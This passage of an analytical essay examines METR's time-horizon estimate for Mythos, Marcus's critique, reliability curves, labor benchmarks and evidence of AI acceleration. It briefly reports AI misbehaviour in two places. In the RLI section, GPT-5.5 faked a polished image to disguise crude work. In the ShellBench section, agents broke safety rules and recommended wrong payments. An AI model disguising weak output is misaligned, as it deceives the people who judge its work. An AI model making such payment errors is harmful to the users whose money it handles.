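| Cap task lengths at eight hours | Down 10% to 15% | 14 to 15 hours |
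| Use another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% | 11 hours or more |
| Correct for noise in human times | Down 36% for Opus 4.6 | 11 hours |
| Leave out public tasks | Down 40% for Opus 4.6 | 10 hours |

Only the first change, from ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, raises the estimate. This change and the correction for noise both concern the human times, and they would largely cancel out. If both applied in full and independently, the Mythos horizon would be about 14 to 16 hours.

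Each figure in the table is within METR's published interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but combining changes to the analysis might produce a figure outside it. Correcting for noise while also leaving out the public tasks lowered the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 by 55%. The same reduction would put Mythos at about 7.5 hours.

METR's interval covers part of the private-task effect, since some of the resampled suites leave out several RE-Bench tasks. It doesn't cover errors in the human times or the choice of curve. When Nguyen and Fithian used a different curve, some of their horizons for models in the flat stretch fell outside METR's original intervals. The real uncertainty about Mythos is therefore wider than 8.5 to 55 hours. Several reasonable analyses would give between 10 and 15 hours, so it is safer to treat 16 hours as a rough central estimate than as the minimum that "at least" implies.

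## Gary Marcus's objections and the question of reliability

Gary Marcus left the statistics alone when he responded to the Mythos result. A few days after METR updated its chart, Marcus assumed for the sake of argument that METR had made the graph carefully, and argued that it still gave people no reason to panic. His post makes five claims:

- The headline figure requires success only half the time, while the main problem with generative AI is that it is unreliable.
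- Mythos "broke" the graph only at the 50% level. At 80% or 95%, METR's existing tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.
- The tasks cover only software, so the result doesn't show that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours.
- Much of the recent progress probably comes from tools such as code interpreters and verification software, and not from larger models.
- Nothing keeps doubling forever, as anyone who extrapolates a baby's weight will discover.

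Marcus also predicted how Mythos would score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, so at least one of his views can be checked against later results.

METR agrees with much of this. On its results page, it says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its note on the method's limits, METR adds that a 50% horizon of a given length doesn't mean people can delegate every shorter task, since some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR and Marcus disagree mainly about forecasting. METR stands by the slope of its trend, while Marcus thinks people should stop extending it.

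### How low a bar is 50%?

METR uses the 50% level because it can estimate that level more robustly than any other, not because a 50% success rate is good enough for most work. Its human testers didn't achieve a much higher rate on long tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* estimates from METR's 2025 data that people succeeded about half the time on tasks of around 1.5 hours, and a little over 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. If METR measured those people as it measures a model, their 50% horizon would be about 1.5 hours.

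That comparison is unfair to the people, some of whom gave up early, and it doesn't show that Mythos is more dependable than a professional engineer. But an even chance of finishing an unfamiliar 16-hour task in one attempt is a harder standard than readers may assume if they think of "50%" as a school exam score.

Marcus is right that the result is much less dramatic under a stricter standard. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for Mythos drops from about 17 hours to about three. But he concedes that the 80% graph has the same general shape, so the lower figure offers only limited reassurance. In the 2025 paper, the doubling time was 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%. Lee puts the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at three hours. Mythos, which Anthropic announced eight months later, has an 80% horizon of about the same length. Raising the standard from 50% to 80% therefore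 delayed the three-hour horizon by less than a year.

### Is there headroom at 80%?

Marcus called Peter Wildeford's worry about a "broken" graph a red herring, although he accepted that Mythos can basically solve all of METR's tasks at the 50% level. METR's data don't fully support that claim, since the fitted curve gives Mythos only about a 39% chance of solving the longest tasks.

The suite still has room to measure growth in the 80% horizon, because it includes many tasks both shorter and longer than three hours. The 80% horizon would have to grow about fivefold to reach the 16-hour limit. That would take about 17 months at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original paper, or less if progress is faster.

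However, the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't a separate measurement. A different result on a 20-hour task would tilt the whole curve and move the three-hour point where it crosses 80%. METR's note calls the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and says a more flexible curve would be better, but the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

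The headroom left at the 80% success threshold also doesn't address Wildeford's point. In a risk assessment, a model that can do something dangerous one time in three is already a problem, so METR needs to know which long tasks a model can complete even occasionally. Marcus's reply is more useful to someone planning to rely on the model's output.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

Many uses require more than 80% reliability, and people often ask METR for a 99% horizon. METR says measuring one would require many more tasks, and that those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend more on the choice of analysis and on any broken tasks. In its note, METR says it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

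A model with a true success rate of 99% has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 unrelated tasks without a failure. A perfect run on 300 tasks would therefore be good evidence that the model does better than 99%, but a perfect run on 30 would be weak evidence. METR would need about 3,000 tasks to have 300 for each doubling in length between a minute and 16 hours. It has 228, and many of them resemble one another.

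Faulty tasks would ruin the measurement even if METR had enough tasks. Suppose mistakes in the instructions or scoring make 2% of the tasks at every length impossible. A flawless model would then score only 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% horizon as zero.

For a 95% horizon, the same calculation gives about 60 tasks per band, or 600 in all. Marcus is very likely right that Mythos has even more room to improve at 95%, but METR's tasks can't show how much. METR expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but as Marcus points out, nobody has the data to confirm this.

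### Ord's half-life

Without enough tasks to measure high reliability directly, researchers have to infer it from the shape of the success curve. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed the simplest shape in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of a task, where the minutes are human working time. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, with the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long they have lasted. An agent's 50% horizon is then its half-life:

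success probability = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the task's length and h is the 50% horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set the success probability to 0.8 and take logarithms:

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322

The 50% horizon is about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. That is close to the result of multiplying probabilities, since three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a combined chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%.

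The model also explains why an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task, since it has to get through both days without failing. Ord took the model's good fit to METR's early data as a sign that long tasks are chains of steps and that agents of the time rarely recovered from a failed step.

When Ord wrote this in 2025, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 and 15 minutes. Their ratio is about 4, which is close enough to 3.1 given the noise. Later models mostly fit worse. From METR's published horizons, the ratio is about 5.5 for Mythos and about 10 for Claude Opus 4.6, although the Opus figure is very rough because the model's 50% horizon is so uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro comes closest to Ord's prediction, at just under 4.

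A higher ratio means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones. If Opus 4.6 had a constant failure rate and a 12-hour half-life, it would fail about 6% of one-hour tasks, but on METR's curve it fails 18%. For Mythos, the corresponding figures are 4% and 9%. On 30-hour tasks, Mythos's chance of success is higher on METR's curve (39%) than under the half-life model (29%).

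### What a flatter curve says about failure

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds one parameter, k, to the half-life formula:

success probability = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

If k is 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, with little change as models improved. For people, k was about 0.37, so a person would do better than an AI agent with the same 50% horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

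An agent might become less likely to fail as it works. Misreading the instructions or choosing the wrong approach can ruin a project in its first hour, and an agent that avoids those mistakes may find the rest fairly easy. But the curve could flatten even if the risk stayed constant within each task, because some tasks are harder per minute than others. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

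Suppose a model has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and two hours on the rest. Its overall success rate would fall to 80% for tasks about 1.4 hours long and to 50% for tasks about 8.3 hours long. The ratio between those lengths is nearly 6, slightly higher than for Mythos, even though the failure rate stays constant throughout each task. Tasks with the two-hour half-life account for almost all the failures at short lengths, and tasks with the 100-hour half-life account for almost all the successes at long lengths.

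METR's data suggest that this mixture explains much of the flatness, because models usually pass every attempt at a task or fail every attempt. A few unexpected failures on easy tasks also contribute. Without the failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes, the ratio for Opus 4.6 would be about 4 instead of 10.

For someone using the model, a flatter curve means that shorter assignments buy less reliability than the half-life model promises.

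The choice of curve matters far more at high reliability. The table compares three curves for Mythos. METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve both pass through METR's published results at 50% and 80%, while the half-life curve is matched only to the 50% result.

| Success rate | Half-life | METR's logistic curve | Weibull curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 hours | 17 hours | 17 hours |
| 80% | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
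| 95% | 1 hour 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 99% | 15 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Even the most generous curve puts the 99% horizon at 15 minutes. The table understates the uncertainty because it forces two of the curves through the same points. In one example Ord gives from Hamilton's fits to METR's data, the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Marcus's complaint about missing data is strongest here, because a 16-hour headline figure is compatible with a model that people can trust with 15-minute tasks, or only with tasks shorter than a minute.

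### Beyond software

METR's own *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) provides the best evidence on Marcus's objection that the graph covers only software. It estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests and tasks in which a model operates a computer. Most of these benchmarks publish only an overall score. For those, METR assumed the average slope from its software tasks, then found the horizon that would produce the score.

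Horizons in science, mathematics and programming were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put this work about two years behind. Inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, and its horizon doubled about every 20 months.

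If the gap in computer use had stayed the same since 2025, a 17-hour time horizon on software tasks would correspond to 10 to 25 minutes of clicking through ordinary programs. Nobody measured this for Mythos, and better vision or mouse control could have closed much of the gap. The study also lacked human completion times for several benchmarks and covered little of the skill involved in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

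The study gives less support to Marcus's own example of something Mythos might not manage, which was watching a new two-hour film and discussing its plot sensibly. METR found that models could already answer well over half of the questions on hour-long videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro got 67% right on videos of 30 to 60 minutes and 82% on those under two minutes. Answering benchmark questions is easier than discussing a film well, but length alone didn't seem to be the obstacle.

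His wider point has held up better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its general index of AI capabilities.

### Tools or larger models

Marcus suspects that code interpreters, verification software and the harnesses around models account for much of the recent progress. One can't confirm or refute this from METR's chart, because METR tests each model together with its harness. But METR gives tools to all the agents it tests, so having a code interpreter can't by itself explain why a new model does better than last year's. Training the model to use the interpreter well might explain it, in which case the dispute is partly about what counts as a better model.

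A November 2026 METR report on Anthropic gives some support to Marcus's doubts about scale. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration in the company's models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research. Scale may still matter, since compute growing at its old rate could still produce much of the underlying progress. The finding also doesn't establish that symbolic tools, which Marcus has long favored, caused the acceleration.

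### The Remote Labor Index prediction

Marcus had a "strong intuition" that Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the benchmark as 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the percentage of projects that pass.

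The leaderboard has no entry for Mythos Preview. The closest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported on that June. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave 16.1% for Fable 5.)

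Marcus was therefore almost certainly right that Mythos Preview would score under 20%, since it was the earlier model. It is unclear whether it would have scored under 10%. Fable 5 also had help that earlier entrants lacked. The evaluators gave it a full desktop with over 30 professional programs and a budget of $150 per project, and paired the working agent with a critic that reviewed its output and sent it back for revision. That supports Marcus's view that the software around a model matters. Opus 4.8 had a similar setup with a $50 budget and scored about half as high, so the model mattered too.

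The result also shows that a software time horizon is a poor guide to performance on other work. METR's curve puts Mythos's chance of success on an 11.5-hour software task at 58%. Fable 5 satisfied the evaluators on about 16% of freelance projects, which had the same median length. Part of the gap comes from stricter judging of the freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator had to open the 3D model to see that it was crude.

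On 9 November 2026, six months after Marcus's post, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. According to Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, the company's published comparison gave it 41.3% on the RLI, with about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe cautions that this is not the share of jobs AI can replace, because the projects exclude client contact and much else that employment involves. A benchmark of separate projects also can't test Marcus's expectation that the number of fully replaceable jobs would stay small "at least for now". But the best score passed the ceiling he had set for Mythos within months, so that figure was a poor basis for assuming that remote work was safe for years.

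He also expected no meaningful improvement on physical jobs. In its 2025 note, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee at only about two minutes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations, including, by Hinchcliffe's account, a score of 64.9% on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Doing a plumber's job is still much harder than succeeding in a simulator.

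### When longer work isn't harder

The RLI also revived an objection from Marcus and Ernest Davis's 2025 critique, that human time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty. They praised the care METR had taken over its tasks but argued that someone could assemble one set of questions that take people 30 seconds on average and another that take 20 minutes, and GPT-4 might get half of each set right. GPT-4's four-minute horizon would then depend on which questions METR chose.

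This goes too far for METR's software tasks, where success falls steeply and fairly regularly as tasks take humans longer. On the RLI, however, the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken professionals and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

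Even programming has exceptions. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance coding jobs, the price of a job had no significant relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should be a reasonable proxy for an engineer's hours, and the METR researcher who wrote the note on the method's limits still doesn't know why price didn't predict success. For the RLI, the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons and continues to report the percentage of projects that a client would accept.

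## What the result says about the speed of AI progress

Marcus expected the doubling to stop eventually, while many people on X thought the Mythos result meant AI had started to improve faster. One model's time horizon can't show whether the pace has changed, because that requires results from many models.

### How METR fits a doubling time

METR takes the models that led the field when they came out, plots the logarithm of each one's 50% horizon against its release date, and fits a straight line:

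log₂(horizon) = a + days / D

Each step of 1 in log₂ is a doubling, so D is the doubling time in days, and the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(365/D) in a year. When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it published several fits:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | TH1.1, with old estimates for the oldest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
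| 2023 onward | Original suite | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6 times |
| 2023 onward | TH1.1 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
| 2024 onward | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times |

The first row is the "about seven months" estimate from the 2025 paper. Later starting years give shorter doubling times, as they would if progress had sped up. But they also leave fewer models to fit, and METR gave no interval for the 89-day figure. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate, since switching to the new suite alone cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The small early doublings that Nguyen and Fithian found also make a trend starting in 2023 look steeper than it should.

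People had noticed the faster growth long before Mythos. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He was somewhat underwhelmed because he had thought an eight-hour horizon was possible by that summer.

As of May 2026, time horizons on METR's chart were doubling about every 105 days, with Mythos left out of the fit. In November, using the longer tasks in TH2, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The two task suites differ too much for a close comparison, but these figures do not suggest that horizons began doubling much faster after Mythos.

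### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which has a time horizon of 12 hours, on 5 February 2026 and announced Mythos Preview 61 days later. In that time, the horizon would grow to 14.9 hours if it doubled every 196 days, or to 19.3 hours if it doubled every 89 days.

METR's estimate of 16 hours lies between the two predictions, and its interval of 8.5 to 55 hours easily contains both. Even with a perfect measurement, it would be hard to tell a steady trend from a fast one after two months, because the predictions differ by a factor of only 1.3. They would need about eight and a half months to differ by a factor of three.

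Opus 4.6 is also a convenient starting point, because it had just doubled the previous record. The next table shows the doubling time needed to get from various earlier models to 17 hours, METR's point estimate, by 7 April, using the corrected horizons that Donahue lists.

| Starting model | Release | 50% horizon | Doubling time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 100 days |
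| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.4 hours | 104 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 74 days |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 76 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 121 days |

Starting from Opus 4.5 makes AI progress look as if it is taking off, while starting from Opus 4.6 makes its speed look unchanged. Longer comparisons are more trustworthy because an error in one horizon matters less when it is spread over more doublings. They give a doubling time of 100 to 104 days, almost exactly the trend already on METR's chart.

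The measurements also make the seven-month trend hard to defend for this period. If Mythos's horizon was 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still be 132 days. If Sonnet's horizon was also at the top of its interval, the doubling time would be 181 days, still less than seven months. Errors in opposite directions are unlikely, because both models took largely the same test. But Mythos adds very little to this argument, since the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 was already 97 days and including Mythos lengthens it to 100.

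Another set of tasks suggests that the jump at Opus 4.6 was partly a quirk of METR's suite. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's idea to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and finds that the horizon doubled every 4.8 months (3.8 to 5.8) from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6. On these tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 37.7 hours and GPT-5.2 had one of 30.6 hours. That 23% lead is about what a steady trend would produce in eight weeks, whereas the lead on METR's tasks was about 100%.

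Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it checked. On those three, models that reason at length before answering made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch found no sign of a change on the fourth, which was built from WeirdML results. It links the speed-up to several changes that came within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks with checkable results) and more computing power spent on each answer. That would mean progress sped up mainly when reasoning models arrived, well over a year before Mythos.

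### Forecasts made before the result

Donahue published a forecast on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, a month before METR's result. It combined each model's scores on many benchmarks into one ability score. Among 14 models released from o1 onward, that score predicted the logarithm of METR's horizon very well (R² = 0.977). Mythos scored 186.6, compared with 177.0 for Opus 4.6. The fitted line gave Mythos a 50% horizon of 16.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours. METR measured about 17 hours and 3.1 hours.

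This was a good forecast, but METR's wide interval, 8.5 to 55 hours, was easy to hit. Donahue's other fits ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours, and only the lowest falls outside it. The same line would have given Opus 4.6 about 9 hours rather than 12, an error of a quarter. The match does suggest that Mythos's horizon was in line with its other scores, and that long software tasks were not a special strength the usual benchmarks had missed.

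A much bolder guess came from *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which put the horizon at 87 hours. It relied on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes for a model from many benchmarks. Anthropic had computed its own version, partly from internal tests, and reported how much faster the score was rising than before. The answer depended heavily on where Anthropic split the data:

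- With the split at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times.
- With the split at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times.

The article used the larger ratio. Two months at 4.28 times the old speed is about 8.6 months of progress. At one doubling every three months, that is 2.86 doublings. Doubling 12 hours 2.86 times gives 87 hours.

The weak step is splitting the data at Opus 4.6, because the new slope then depends almost entirely on Mythos, and any luck in its score would look like a dramatic acceleration. The article itself notes a discrepancy. The jump on Anthropic's graph looked like six months of progress, which would have given about 48 hours. With the split at Opus 4.5, the same arithmetic gives 28 hours.

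METR's upper limit of 55 hours counts against the 87, although METR tested an earlier and probably weaker version than the one Anthropic scored. Later events were less kind to the article's thought experiment, in which horizons double every month and pass 11,000 hours by the end of 2026. The article called this unlikely and thought Mythos was probably an outlier. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old ECI line. (Mythos reportedly belongs to a larger class of model than the Opus series, so Opus 4.7 is not a clean test of whether the pace had fallen back.)

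In January, Ajeya Cotra, who had recently joined METR, forecast a median time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she explains that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because recent growth might have been faster. In March, after seeing Opus 4.6, she abandoned that forecast and guessed over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

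Mythos passed the 20th percentile of her January forecast for the end of the year eight months early. The 40-hour tasks reported for GPT-6 Astra in November make her January median clearly too low. It is not yet known whether her March revision will prove right, but it was plausible, since a horizon of 17 hours in April that doubles every 105 days reaches 100 hours on the last day of December.

Cotra also doubted whether such long horizons would mean much. People can't split up the debugging of one failing test, but they can divide a month-long project fairly well and should nearly always divide a year-long one. If most big projects are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks, an agent that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on a project of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because teams benefit when everyone understands the whole project.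 The argument is still a good reason to be wary of extending METR's line to tasks that take years, since few such tasks meet METR's requirement that a task can't be split.

### Has the curve already turned?

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the growth was not exponential at all. They fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its turning point had already passed. An S-curve looks exponential at first, then bends and levels off at a ceiling L:

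horizon = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the turning point and k sets how quickly the curve rises. At t₀ the exponential term equals 1, so the horizon is half of L.

That makes the claim testable. At the beginning of February, METR's longest published horizon was 6.6 hours, for GPT-5.2. If the turning point was already in the past, and the curve describes horizons in hours, the ceiling could be no more than about 13 hours. METR put Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours that month and later corrected the figure to 12. In May it put Mythos at about 17 hours, but the interval begins at 8.5, so this measurement did not strictly rule out a 13-hour ceiling. The reports of week-long tasks in November did rule it out, unless they were wrong by a factor of three. Newsroom America also reports METR's finding that some capabilities were still growing exponentially on the new suite.

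A later turning point remains possible, and METR's data are poorly suited to finding one. On its results page, METR rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny changes in the data can greatly change the ceiling of a curve fitted only to its early part. The second reason counts equally against Ge and colleagues and against a confident forecast of endless doubling.

A slowdown is most likely in work that computers can't score. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. A program can't check a choice of research direction in the same way, and models were weaker at making that choice in METR's November tests. Growth could continue on METR's chart while progress slows in the parts of research that determine how useful the coding is.

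### Was Mythos on trend?

Ramez Naam gave the least dramatic interpretation of the Mythos scores. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, he used a Claude Opus model to convert Anthropic's internal score for Mythos to Epoch's public scale, where it looked much closer to trend. The article did not check the conversion, but it reports that the score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match its public score.

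Donahue's ability scores, which are based on the companies' published benchmark results, give Naam some support. Opus 4.6 gained 9.4 points over Opus 4.5 in 73 days, and Mythos gained 9.6 points over Opus 4.6 in 61 days. The rate of improvement therefore rose by about 22%, far less than the fourfold jump in Anthropic's most dramatic fit. However, the Mythos score is based on only ten benchmarks, and Mythos was close to the maximum on several of them, which may have hidden some of the gain.

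Anthropic attributed the advance to human research and said it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had not helped them significantly. It kept the details secret. If Anthropic was right, the jump was not yet the result of the feedback loop that people meant by "taking off", in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got much better evidence on this question when its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 people and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) mostly uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and does not depend on the saturated task suite. A model's AECI score can keep rising after METR's longest tasks stop being hard for it.

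METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from AECI scores alone was 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the earlier rate in a single year.

These numbers also depend on how the data are analyzed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. For AI as a whole, 1.4 is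 probably the safer number to quote.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal Slack polls, staff said the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR gave this very little weight, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because people had answered quickly and one person's speed isn't the same as the company's. Infobae says the estimate may also be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

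Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a skeptic who thought the report "is missing too much". Cotra, who found the results alarming, also wanted much more concrete evidence.

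In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also thought the public version of the risk report understated the acceleration. METR published this criticism of the company that gave it access, so it was not simply repeating what it was told, but readers still have to trust its judgment of the hidden data.

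### Evidence from revenue and older forecasts

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8 times in early 2026. The combined growth rate rose because Anthropic, whose revenue had been growing about ten times a year, became a larger share of the total. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three to four times a year, and neither company's growth rate had changed.

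METR's result also surprised people who follow the question closely. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low but could still be right. Cotra's January forecast was also too low, but her miss is weaker evidence of a new acceleration because the 131-day doubling time that METR published that same month, starting from Opus 4.5's five hours, already leads to just over 40 hours by the end of 2026.

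### A single jump or a steeper slope

The underlying question in the May debate was whether Mythos was a one-time jump, after which progress would continue at its old rate, or the start of faster progress. A single model above the trend is consistent with both, so only later models can show which is right. For months, the public had few later models that helped answer the question.

Zvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's graph rule that out. Peter Wildeford made the same point in November, writing that the acceleration is visible only to those who count the internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

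In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the graph several ways and preferred a substantial jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. This also fits the points quite well, and would mean that part of METR's 1.9-fold increase in slope was a one-time gain. Either way, the lower of Anthropic's two April estimates has held up. That estimate split the data at Opus 4.5 and gave a slope of 28.8 points a year, 1.86 times the earlier one. METR's later trend, with six more months of models, rose by about 29 points a year.

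The May figure could not show whether AI progress had sped up. If Anthropic's progress had continued at the previous year's pace, METR would have measured Mythos at roughly 18 hours. If horizons had begun doubling twice as fast when Opus 4.6 came out, the measurement would have been about 27 hours, still well inside the published interval.

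## Why companies hesitate to hand over long tasks

Four days after METR added Mythos to its chart, the writer James Pethokoukis argued in Faster, Please! that the new record would not by itself persuade American companies to "hand over the wheel". In his headline, he granted that AI can do the work and said the problem was trust.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few users inside OpenAI were comfortable running many agents but that most used them sparingly and hesitantly. A bank or an insurer has more reasons to hold back, since it has to send its data to an outside company and can't ask the model's developers for help.

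Pethokoukis may have conceded too much, though. Much of the evidence suggests that agents often can't yet do the work in the form a company needs. If so, hesitation is a sensible response, not just nervousness.

### Where a job differs from a test task

METR's tasks come with complete instructions that don't change partway through. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* describes AI as completing tasks while people pursue goals. In its example, a lawyer is ready to settle a trust case between siblings when the client suddenly decides to go to court. The client no longer needs the settlement papers, even if they are flawless, and the lawyer has to work out what to do instead.

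METR's suite can't measure this ability because, according to METR's note on the method's limits, none of the tasks involves several exchanges with a person. The author therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project alone or would need a manager's usual feedback.

Mistakes can also do more harm at work. An agent that fails a METR task only misses out on credit, while one with access to a company's accounts can pay the wrong bill. ShellBench, a benchmark released in November 2026, tests agents on everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect payments 40.3% of the time.

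Someone who looked only at the final result would have missed some of these errors, because about 10% of the attempts with a generally correct result still broke a safety requirement. The agents were also inconsistent. The researchers ran every task three times under identical conditions, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half the tasks.

### What METR found on messier tasks

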